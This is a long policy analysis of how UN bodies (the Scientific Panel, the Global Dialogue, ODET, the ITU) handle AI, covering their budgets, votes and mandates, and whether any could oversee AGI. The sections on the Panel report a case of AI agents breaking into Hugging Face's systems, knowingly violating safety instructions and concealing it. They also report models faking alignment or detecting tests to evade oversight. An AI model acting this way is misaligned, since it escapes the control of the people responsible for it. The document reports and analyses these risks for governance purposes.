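Governments and the Secretariat spent the first 17 months agreeing the panel's terms and filling its seats, which critics can cite as evidence that the Assembly is slow. The experts then produced a report in less than five months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. An AGI body with the same modest powers might take about as long to set up. If its sponsors wanted it to certify or inspect anything, negotiating its terms would presumably take longer than the 11 months spent on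 the panel's.

The quick report was also provisional. The Panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the Panel as considerably agile because it will report every year. That may be agile for the UN, but AI changes a lot in a year. The Panel acknowledged this when it cited tests of AI agents on machine-learning research. It wrote that systems had improved since those tests, so readers should treat the results as a minimum. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act well. At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait, UN News (2026) reported.

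The resolution addresses the problem by letting the Panel issue thematic briefs at any time. So far, the September brief is the only test of how well this works.

### The vote on the members

States adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although that same morning it asked for one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against that text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions. The European Union welcomed the consensus on the AI resolution, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked all delegations to support the outcome.

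The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 names. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026).

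The result shows that the leading AI state cannot block a body of this type. Abstentions do not count under the Assembly's voting rules, so with 119 states voting yes or no, even a two-thirds majority would have needed only 80 votes. A coalition of the same size could create an AGI organ and, if its members were willing to depart from the usual practice of adopting budgets by consensus, give it regular funding. Support was slightly less universal than the margin suggests, because 72 of the 193 members recorded no position.

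But the votes came mostly from countries that do not build frontier systems. According to the Panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The US government is therefore best placed to make frontier developers open their records, but it denies the UN's competence.

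So far this has done the Panel little visible harm. Its members include two Americans, the data-mining researcher Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States also took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level, where Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Experts can read published research and governments can meet without American consent, but testing unreleased models in American laboratories would require it, and a majority of 117 to 2 would make very little difference.

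### Were the members chosen for political reasons?

The American delegation also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because of what it described as his close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39, so it abstained.

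Guterres replied that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The Assembly appointed exactly the people he recommended, so governments did not trade individual seats on the floor. The members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

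These are reasonable safeguards against open bargaining. They give less insight into particular choices, because the resolution required the Secretary-General to publish his criteria but not his reasons for preferring one candidate to another. A body that certified AGI systems would face much stronger suspicion about how its members were chosen, since their judgements could cost a company a great deal of money.

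No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The limit keeps the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, from dominating the Panel, but it also leaves them with a tenth of the seats, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. This probably does little harm to a review of published research, because good researchers work in many countries. It would be a bigger problem for a body that needed people with recent experience of building frontier systems.

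Independence after appointment is a separate matter. The British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the title of a Tech Policy Press article, cited by Tanner and colleagues, that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The Panel had described the report as a broad consensus and said it had full discretion over the content. It did not expect every member to endorse every point.

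### What the Panel has written, and how far it covers AGI

The preliminary report has chapters on science, the economy, security, human rights, culture and governance. It covers crop forecasts, mistranslated medical advice and sexualised deepfakes of children as well as loss of control. A government with no AI industry would find more about its immediate problems in this report than in one devoted to AGI.

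AGI has a marginal place in the Scientific Panel's report. The Panel mentioned the term when explaining how the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has shifted, but did not use it in any chapter or section heading. It concentrated on general-purpose models and on agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its discussion of them covers much of what worries people about AGI, though under other names. The Panel found that existing oversight does not reliably catch systems that pretend to share their developers' aims or that recognise when they are being tested. It also noted that developers were using AI to write much of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control harder.

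The Panel's mandate would let it do more on AGI. It covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI without excluding any civilian kind, and the members may set up whatever working groups they need. So the lack of a group on AGI, which Bengio regretted, is the members' own decision and does not result from placing the Panel under the General Assembly. Their open-ended list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets, but not AGI.

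The first brief they published was not on the list either. It covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after the July attack and a month after METR's investigation, which is fast for an official international assessment. The Panel released it as an advance unedited version while world leaders were in New York. The 22 leaders called for stronger control of frontier models on the same day, so the brief can hardly have prompted their call unless drafts had circulated beforehand.

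The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to Bengio, researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had chosen to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group.

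The Panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, in which case better isolation would help a great deal. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In that case, better isolation might stop working once agents understood it and could plan around it. The members declined to estimate the probability or date of a severe loss of control, but they did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

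In keeping with the Panel's mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. It also finds that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This bears directly on the case for a permanent body, because someone would have to collect the incident reports. The Panel, which meets partly online and synthesises what others have published, has no mandate to do so.

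This is weak in the sense that no state or company has to do anything in response. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. That argument is fairly strong for a body whose members include Russians, Chinese, Americans and Iranians, and whose findings all those governments are supposed to accept. But anyone who wants rules would need a second body to write them.

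### No right to company data

The brief on the break-in relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and published research. The Panel had no right to demand logs or question the engineers, so its work depends largely on developers' willingness to share information. Its preliminary report had already noted that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Without standardised independent testing, the Panel wrote, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

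The Panel did not need private data for most of the preliminary report, because it was reviewing existing research. The September brief shows that the Panel can also cover an incident without such data, provided that the companies disclose it and someone competent investigates. In this case the agents had broken into another company's systems, which made the incident hard to keep quiet. The Panel might never learn of a similar failure that stayed inside one laboratory.

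METR's investigation also suggests a partial remedy, because it shows that outside investigators can examine such an incident without state authority. The resolution lets the Panel consult external experts informally, and Guterres has invited staff of frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it. An Assembly organ could seek formal access agreements with developers, but these would be voluntary, and a company could presumably end them if it disliked the findings.

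The Panel depends on published work, and a very similar assessment exists outside the UN, which raises the question of what the UN placement adds. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in a review that governments had commissioned at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England. Representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, advised them. The report appeared in February, five months before the Panel's, and the Panel cited it for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the reliance on developers' goodwill. The Panel has therefore added fairly little so far on the science of risk. Its contribution is a mandate from the whole Assembly and a much broader set of subjects, many of which matter more to poorer countries.

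### Borrowed staff and donated money

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", which in practice means no new regular-budget money. It also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, as long as the contributions are public.

ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which has 21 people listed in the preliminary report. Nine of them, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, come from ODET, and two of those nine worked on fundraising and logistics. Three more, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. To protect the Panel's independence, these three answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administration. The other nine were rapporteurs from the ITU, UNESCO, the industrial development organisation UNIDO, the UN human rights office and the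 department for peace operations.

The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The secretariat thanked them, writing that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. It did not say how much they gave, so it is unclear how much the work cost or how long the money will last.

One advantage of relying on donations is that governments could agree to the Panel without first fighting over its budget. No AI company appears among the donors, and there is no sign that donors influenced the findings. Still, the resolution would allow an AI company to donate, and a government that dislikes a report can decline to give again. A yearly literature review can survive uncertain funding, but an AGI observatory that had to monitor developments continuously would have trouble keeping specialists.

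### Two days in Geneva

Attendance counts for the first Dialogue differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' figures of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, more than four fifths of the UN's members came, making the Dialogue more representative than the AI initiatives outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion among policy experts, in which more than one participant saw the Geneva meeting as the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance.

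Those governments were more concerned with capacity-building than with AGI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. The resolution has a similar emphasis to the governments. It describes the Dialogue's purpose as helping AI contribute to development and closing digital divides, and lists safe and trustworthy systems as one of seven topics.

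The statements in Geneva also revealed disagreement on basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, whereas those by the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Analysis on EJIL: Talk! found very little on which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security, and judged universal access to the technology the theme most likely to yield commitments. An AGI body under the Assembly would need the same governments' support, and its sponsors might need to offer access or training in return for votes on safety.

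The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw views converging in four areas. The first two listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had wanted the summary to include red lines, including bans on AI that enhances chemical or nuclear threats and on lethal uses of force. At least the ban on lethal uses of force would have conflicted with the military exclusion.

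*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder. Joris de Mooij, who wrote the paper, expects the second Dialogue to go further than the first. A yearly meeting is also slow to respond to events. METR reported on the OpenAI break-in in August 2026, and the next Dialogue will not meet until May 2027. Governments that wanted to respond sooner had to use the Assembly itself or act outside it, as the Finnish and Norwegian leaders did.

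### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha, took up their role on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, as well as running the meeting, they must lead negotiations among governments on common understandings, which will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution assigns that review to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues date it to the May meeting.

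At the review, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. Some experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the Panel has three years. The text is less clear, because it provides for an annual Dialogue with no end date but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but the Assembly could change or end their mandate before then.

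The Assembly can therefore extend a subsidiary organ's work without a treaty, and can close it as easily. The review is an opportunity for supporters of an AGI body, because states could use it to ask the Panel for a standing working group on AGI or a system to collect incident reports, and attach some regular funding. The Panel has written that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

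## The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, housed in the Secretariat

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the Secretariat office that handles AI for the UN, opened on 1 January 2025. Its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, reports directly to the Secretary-General. Its five stated functions are advising UN leaders on technology, promoting digital cooperation, hosting policy discussions with governments and companies, coordinating the UN's own work and supporting the Global Digital Compact. An AGI office in the Secretariat would probably start with similar functions, so ODET's short history is a fair guide to how quickly such an office could open and how few resources it might have.

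### From an envoy to an office

António Guterres first suggested a technology envoy in his 2018 strategy on new technologies. An expert panel on digital cooperation reported in June 2019, and Guterres set out the envoy's functions in a "road map" in 2020. The first envoy took up the post in 2021, about three years after Guterres suggested it. Donations paid for the envoy's office, so Guterres did not need regular-budget money for it.

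In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would take over the activities and resources of his Envoy on Technology. He sent the Assembly his proposal on 8 November, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. ACABQ, the expert committee that advises the Assembly on budgets, responded on 16 December, and the Assembly made its decision on 24 December. ODET opened on 1 January 2025, 101 days after the Assembly adopted the Compact.

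This is much faster than the Scientific Panel, whose terms of reference alone took 11 months. But ODET began largely as the envoy's office with a new name and a new source of money. UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the change as a transition. Deadlines in the Compact also helped. It called for certain documents during 2025, including a report on how to finance AI training and resources for poorer countries, and the Secretariat cited these deadlines when ACABQ asked why the proposal was urgent.

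An AGI office with no predecessor would probably take longer than 101 days, but it need not take three years, since much of the time before 2021 was spent on an expert panel and a strategy that no rule required. The fastest option would be a small AGI unit inside ODET. During consultations on the new office, states asked for a mandate flexible enough to cover new technologies as they appear, and the UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies". The Secretary-General could presumably assign AGI to ODET without a new mandate from the Assembly, though finding people to do the work would be harder.

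### Ten posts refused

Guterres asked for $2.69 million for 2025, mostly for the salaries of 16 people. Six of the posts, including Gill's, already existed, and he wanted to move their funding from donations to the regular budget. The other ten would have been new: a director, eight other professionals and an administrative assistant. Their titles covered policy research, partnerships, coordination, reporting and administration. Even if the Assembly had approved every post, nobody at ODET would have had the job of testing AI models.

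The cost would also have risen quickly, since the Secretariat assumed that the new posts would be vacant for half of 2025. It expected to need $3.44 million for 2026.

ACABQ advised the Assembly to refuse all ten. It wanted a clearer account of how ODET's coordinating role would fit with existing arrangements, and more justification for the increase in policy staff. It recommended starting with the six existing posts and reconsidering the rest in the next budget. It also recommended cutting $13,900 from the request for travel and $11,100 from the request for consultants. The Assembly's Fifth Committee followed the advice, according to CADE, and ODET received six posts and $1.62 million, about 60 per cent of what Guterres had wanted.

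The first objection was a little unfair, because the Secretariat had already carried out two surveys of the UN's digital work, one of them covering more than 40 UN entities. But the Secretariat had also given ACABQ a list of five existing groups that coordinate the UN system, including one on AI, so the advisers' worry about a sixth was understandable.

Two other offices suggest that the result was not inevitable and could have been worse. The UN Youth Office, created in 2023, began with 16 regular-budget posts. Guterres also wanted a special envoy for future generations, at the same rank as Gill, and planned to fund the post with donations in 2025. ACABQ did not agree, and the envoy's office never opened, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). Even with a donor for an AGI office, a Secretary-General might therefore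 still need ACABQ's agreement to appoint someone senior to run it.

Member states thus control a Secretariat office mainly by deciding which posts it gets. They cannot tell its staff what to conclude, but they can decide whether it gets a second policy researcher. A government that disliked the UN's work on AGI could therefore try to weaken the office without arguing about AGI. Asking whether the work duplicated something else might be enough to do so in a committee that tries to agree on budgets by consensus.

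### Who paid before 2025

At the end of November 2024, the envoy's office listed 11 positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professional officers, whose governments usually pay for them. Apart from Gill, only two held professional posts above the most junior grades.

Between January 2021 and 20 November 2024 the office received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions, or about $1.4 million a year. The donors were as follows:

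| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| European Union | $1,794,475 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy | $1,500,000 |
| Digital cooperation fund, run through the UN Development Programme | $583,938 |
| Japan | $321,197 |
| UNICEF, the UN children's fund | $274,268 |
| Switzerland | $200,000 |
| United Kingdom | $194,693 |
| Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation | $93,458 |
| Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, a group of French-speaking countries | $39,752 |

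These sums come to about $5.0 million, so about $270,000 of the official total has no named donor. The European Union and the McGovern Foundation together gave more than 60 per cent. No AI company is on the list, and neither is the government of the United States or China.

There is no evidence that the donors steered the envoy's work, and the funding mix looks harmless for a convening office. It would be more awkward for an office that assessed AGI developers. The European Union regulates AI companies itself, and most of the leading ones are American. If the office criticised one of them while relying on European money, the company and its government could easily complain that its funding had biased it.

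Moving six posts to the regular budget largely solved this problem for ODET's core staff. The $1.62 million for 2025 was slightly more than the envoy had received in donations in an average year. ODET still planned to raise donations for extra activities, but the Secretariat told ACABQ that it was not counting on the old agreements to continue.

### The second attempt and the 2026 cuts

ACABQ had left room for ODET to grow, and in May 2025 Guterres tried again to expand it. In the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), he requested more money for ODET as part of the increases meant to carry out the Pact for the Future, but this time he asked for only three more posts. In March, however, he had launched UN80, a programme to save money, review the tasks that states have given the UN and reorganise its structure. By September he had revised the budget downwards for most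 of the Secretariat, including ODET.

| Stage | Regular-budget posts | Money for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres's request for 2025 | 16 | $2.69 million |
| Approved for 2025 | 6 | $1.62 million |
| First proposal for 2026 (May 2025) | 9 | $1.90 million |
| Revised proposal for 2026 (September 2025) | 8 | $1.61 million |

Under the revised proposal, ODET would gain two mid-level officers and a junior one and lose its only administrative assistant. It would pay for the new officers largely by giving up consultants and cutting travel from $133,100 to $38,100. The travel cut would hurt an office that exists to bring people together, though it can hold many of its meetings online.

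The Assembly adopted a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion without a vote on 30 December 2025. This was about 7 per cent less than in 2025 and cut some 2,900 posts, or almost 19 per cent. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the budget largely reflected Guterres's proposed cuts. ODET therefore probably has about eight regular-budget posts and $1.6 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the total. It must have other staff, because nine of its people were working for the Scientific Panel's secretariat in 2026. Gifts or loans from elsewhere presumably cover the difference.

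ODET fared better than the rest of the Secretariat, gaining posts on paper while the organisation lost nearly a fifth of its posts. Guterres may have protected it, but he also concentrated the cuts on the larger departments, and ODET was too small to yield much in savings. The Youth Office, also small, kept its 16 posts but faced a 14.5 per cent budget cut.

### Approved money that does not arrive

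A budget only authorises spending; the cash comes from member states, and many pay late or not at all. By the end of September 2025, the UN had collected 66.2 per cent of that year's dues, according to IISD (2025). On 1 December, members owed $1.586 billion, including $709 million from earlier years.

The shortage affects offices that did not cause it. Early in 2025 the Secretariat set out to save about $600 million, roughly 17 per cent, by restricting spending and hiring. An office may therefore be unable to fill a post that the Fifth Committee has approved.

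Until this year, a budget rule made the problem worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to member states at the end of each budget period, even to states that had not paid. If it left posts empty because it had no cash, it had to credit states with money it had never received. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it holds. Without the change, it would have had to credit members with $420 million in January 2027, or about 13 per cent of the 2026 regular budget. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, said that the change prevented a crash but did not solve the underlying problem. He expected the regular budget to run out of cash by the end of August unless more dues came in. The United States, the largest contributor, would end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more, he said in Xinhua's *UN reform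 of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

ODET's funding therefore remains uncertain, even though its staff have moved from donations to the regular budget. The office relied on a few sympathetic donors under the envoy, and its core posts now depend on dues from all members, especially from a government that rejects global control of AI and is not paying in full.

The next budget offers little room for growth. In October 2026, Guterres proposed $3.302 billion and 11,150 posts for 2027, $40.8 million less than in 2026. He also wanted to abolish or downgrade 14 senior posts (Babs-Kufeji, *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget*, 2026). The United States wants to go further. In September, State Department spokesman Luke Ortega spoke of cutting more than $1 billion and potentially 4,000 positions to take the UN "back to basics" (IANS, *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*,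 2026). A new AGI office under another Under-Secretary-General would add spending and a senior post when Guterres is proposing to cut both. A unit of three or four people inside ODET would be easier to defend.

### Reach without authority

The main advantage of ODET's position is access. Its budget is in the section for the UN's overall policymaking and direction, and its head can take a concern directly to the Secretary-General. It belongs to no single field, as the Advisory Body had wanted. It has staff in New York, where governments keep their main UN missions, and in Geneva, close to many of the agencies that work on technology. It also has a site in Valencia.

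Small delegations probably gain most from this. The Secretariat told ACABQ that ODET would give them a "first port of call" in the UN system. When Gill visited Hanoi in January 2026, Viet Nam's deputy foreign minister, Đặng Hoàng Giang, asked the UN to help the country take part in the Scientific Panel and in a network for building AI skills (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam, UN pledge to deepen cooperation on global technology governance*, 2026). An AGI office could similarly explain an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face to governments that have no AI specialists of their own.

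ODET can ask the UN's specialised agencies to coordinate their AI work but cannot instruct them to, because the Secretariat promised ACABQ "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". It has even less leverage over states and companies. It can invite them to meetings, as it did on 21 September 2026 with a one-day event in New York on AI science, policy and capacity, announced in UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. It could not impose the mandatory testing that 22 leaders called for that day, however many staff it had.

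Without those powers, a Secretariat office could still keep a register of AGI incidents that companies report voluntarily, or help governments rehearse their response to an incident. Developers might even prefer to confide in an office that cannot punish them. But companies could still withhold their most serious incidents.

Expertise is another weak point, because ODET has to hire under UN rules. Its six regular posts, including the Under-Secretary-General's, cost $1.29 million in 2025, an average of about $215,000 each. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers much more. The UN also aims to reduce the number of countries underrepresented among its staff, which makes it harder to hire several people from the few countries where most frontier developers work. There were 26 underrepresented countries in August 2026, two fewer than two years before, and in allAfrica's *'Need for UN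 Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026), Guterres listed that drop among the achievements of his reforms.

This matters less than it might seem for ODET's present job, because coordinators and diplomats can do most of the work and the Scientific Panel brings in outside researchers whom ODET does not have to employ. An office that evaluated frontier models itself could not rely on part-time experts to the same extent. It would need its own engineers and computing power, and ODET's whole yearly budget would cover little of the computing.

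### A new Secretary-General

The UN's AI work has depended heavily on Guterres. He proposed the envoy, convened the Advisory Body, asked twice for more ODET posts and repeatedly raised AI in public. In his farewell address to the Assembly in September 2026, he asked whether states would govern AI "before it governs us" (The Korea Times' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, and his successor is not yet known.

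By 4 December 2026 the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on any of the eight candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the latest with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of those against were from permanent members, any of which can veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members. The ballots are secret, so it is impossible to say whether the candidates' views on AI affected the votes. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) does, though, list AI among the subjects that divide the five permanent members.

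Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree. Some diplomats think a current under-secretary-general might serve as a caretaker from 1 January. A caretaker could keep ODET running but would be poorly placed to propose a new AGI office, especially during a round of cuts.

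ODET is more secure than the envoy's office was. It is now based on the Compact and Assembly resolution 79/258, so a new Secretary-General with other priorities could not simply let it lapse. He or she could still replace Gill, give little weight to the office's advice or request less money for it. A Secretary-General who cared about AGI could instead assign the subject to ODET on the first day in office. But the Secretary-General's support is a weak basis for work that may have to continue for decades, because each new appointment would put that support in doubt again.

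The next Secretary-General will also inherit a 2027 budget that Guterres drafted. The 2028 regular budget will be the first that he or she can prepare from the start. The Assembly will consider it in the same session as the review of the Global Digital Compact, so states that want ODET to take on AGI could decide on the task and the staff posts for it together.

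## The ITU and UNESCO, specialised agencies that already work on AI

States could give responsibility for AGI to an existing agency instead of founding a new one. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva manages radio frequencies and writes technical standards. UNESCO in Paris, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, produced the first worldwide agreement on the ethics of AI. Both have a founding treaty, nearly universal membership and people who work on AI. But neither agency tests or controls powerful models, and either could start only if its members wanted it to.

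### How the ITU works

European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines. It now has 194 member states and rests on two treaties, a constitution and a convention. The ITU's purposes, listed in Article 1 of the constitution, concern telecommunications. Every four years the members hold a plenipotentiary conference, where they elect the secretary-general, approve plans and budgets, and can amend the treaties. A Council of 48 member states governs the ITU between conferences. The Council members elected for 2027–2030 include the United States and China, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

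More than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society groups also belong to the ITU. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that they attend the plenipotentiary as observers, with no vote and few chances to speak. They have more influence in the study groups, where their engineers help write the standards. An AGI body could copy this arrangement by having developers' engineers help design tests while governments make the political decisions.

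ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Companies mostly follow them anyway, because a telephone that cannot connect to other networks is hard to sell. Safety standards for AGI would lack that incentive, because a model that ignores them still works, and its developer may save time and money.

The ITU administers some binding rules, including the Radio Regulations, a treaty that governs the use of frequencies and satellite orbits. A board of 12 members considers appeals in disputes. States have good reason to comply, since interference can spoil their own signals too. Even so, the Council of the European Union complains in its *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) that interference with satellite navigation endangers aircraft and ships. The Council proposes that the ITU, which cannot shut down jammers itself, give states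 more technical help.

### A narrow mandate and a wide programme

The ITU's main instructions on AI come from a resolution of its 2022 conference, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), usually called Resolution 214. It covers only AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs". Under the resolution, the ITU should use AI to make networks more efficient and encourage networks that can support AI. It does not cover the safety of AI models in general.

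ITU's secretariat has interpreted its mandates broadly. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) reports more than 100 AI activities, including farming advice in Lesotho and planned AI clubs for schools in five African countries. The best known is AI for Good, a programme and yearly summit that began in 2017 and has more than 50 UN partners. The 2026 summit and a related forum together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the summit.

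The ITU's AI for Good programme brings together many of the people an AGI body would want to consult, but its purpose is to find and spread useful applications. If the ITU also had to declare some systems too dangerous to deploy, it would be judging companies whose products it had been showing to governments.

The ITU has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards and related documents. Many concern subjects such as network management, image compression and speech quality. A few are much more relevant to AGI. One study group is working on security threats from AI agents and on ways to establish an agent's identity. Such standards could help investigators trace agents to a developer, and the Advisory Body suggested untraceable systems as one threshold for considering a stronger institution. A group of academics who advise the ITU is also preparing a report that will cover AGI, sustainability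 and new forms of computing.

### Tasks without money

ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) proposes spending a one-off 1 million Swiss francs on AI, out of a 2025 surplus of 11.4 million. That is about 0.6 per cent of the agency's regular budget for the year, which was 164.3 million. The paper also describes a backlog in one of the agency's core services, the registration of satellite networks. Applications were taking about 14 months to process, and the secretariat wanted extra staff to cut this to about four. An agency with such delays is not an obvious choice for assessing AI models that developers replace within months.

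Each member state chooses how many "contributory units" to pay the ITU. Each unit has cost 318,000 Swiss francs since 2006. ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (2026) calculates that raising this amount in line with Geneva prices would have brought in another 54.6 million francs over the four years. The plan instead foresees a moderate cut in staff. It also lists stable funding for AI among the things the ITU cannot afford, so its AI work will continue to depend mostly on gifts and occasional savings.

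The ITU's member states have contributed to this problem. In the four years before the plan, three ITU world conferences passed resolutions that needed more than 15 million francs in unbudgeted funding. If member states assigned AGI to the ITU, they might again fail to budget for the work.

Companies could supply some of the money. According to the draft plan, "sector members", which include companies, will pay about 56 million francs in dues over the four years, compared with 453 million from states. Sector members also gave 4.3 million of the roughly 24.5 million francs in voluntary contributions that ITU (2026) lists for 2025. The agency already works with Google.org, Google's charitable arm, on AI training. That relationship would be awkward if the agency had to certify one of Google's models.

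### What the 2026 conference decided

The ITU held its most recent plenipotentiary conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) describes the purpose of the standards as "more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies, which is close to the 2022 wording. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that the conference also approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031. None of the announced priorities involves AGI, the evaluation of frontier models or the loss of human control.

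The United States had wanted to narrow the mandate. It proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" in Resolution 214 with "super intelligence", removing references to shared concerns, and prohibiting ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. If members had accepted all three changes, the resolution would have referred to something very like AGI while barring the ITU from supporting its governance.

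The proposal matched the American rejection of global AI governance. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had also expressed this position at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

The European Union's position was milder. It supported the ITU's AI work "within its mandate", such as the AI for Good summits, but wanted the agency to avoid duplicating other organisations' work and wanted no increase in the contributory unit. The EU regulates AI itself, so its caution seems to concern the ITU's role more than regulation. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, likewise accepted ITU studies on AI only if they stayed within the agency's technical field.

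There was some interest in a broader discussion. The RCC, a regional group of communications authorities that includes Russia's, considered a proposal on the opportunities and risks of AI, according to its *58th Meeting of the Working Group on Cooperation with the ITU* (2026).

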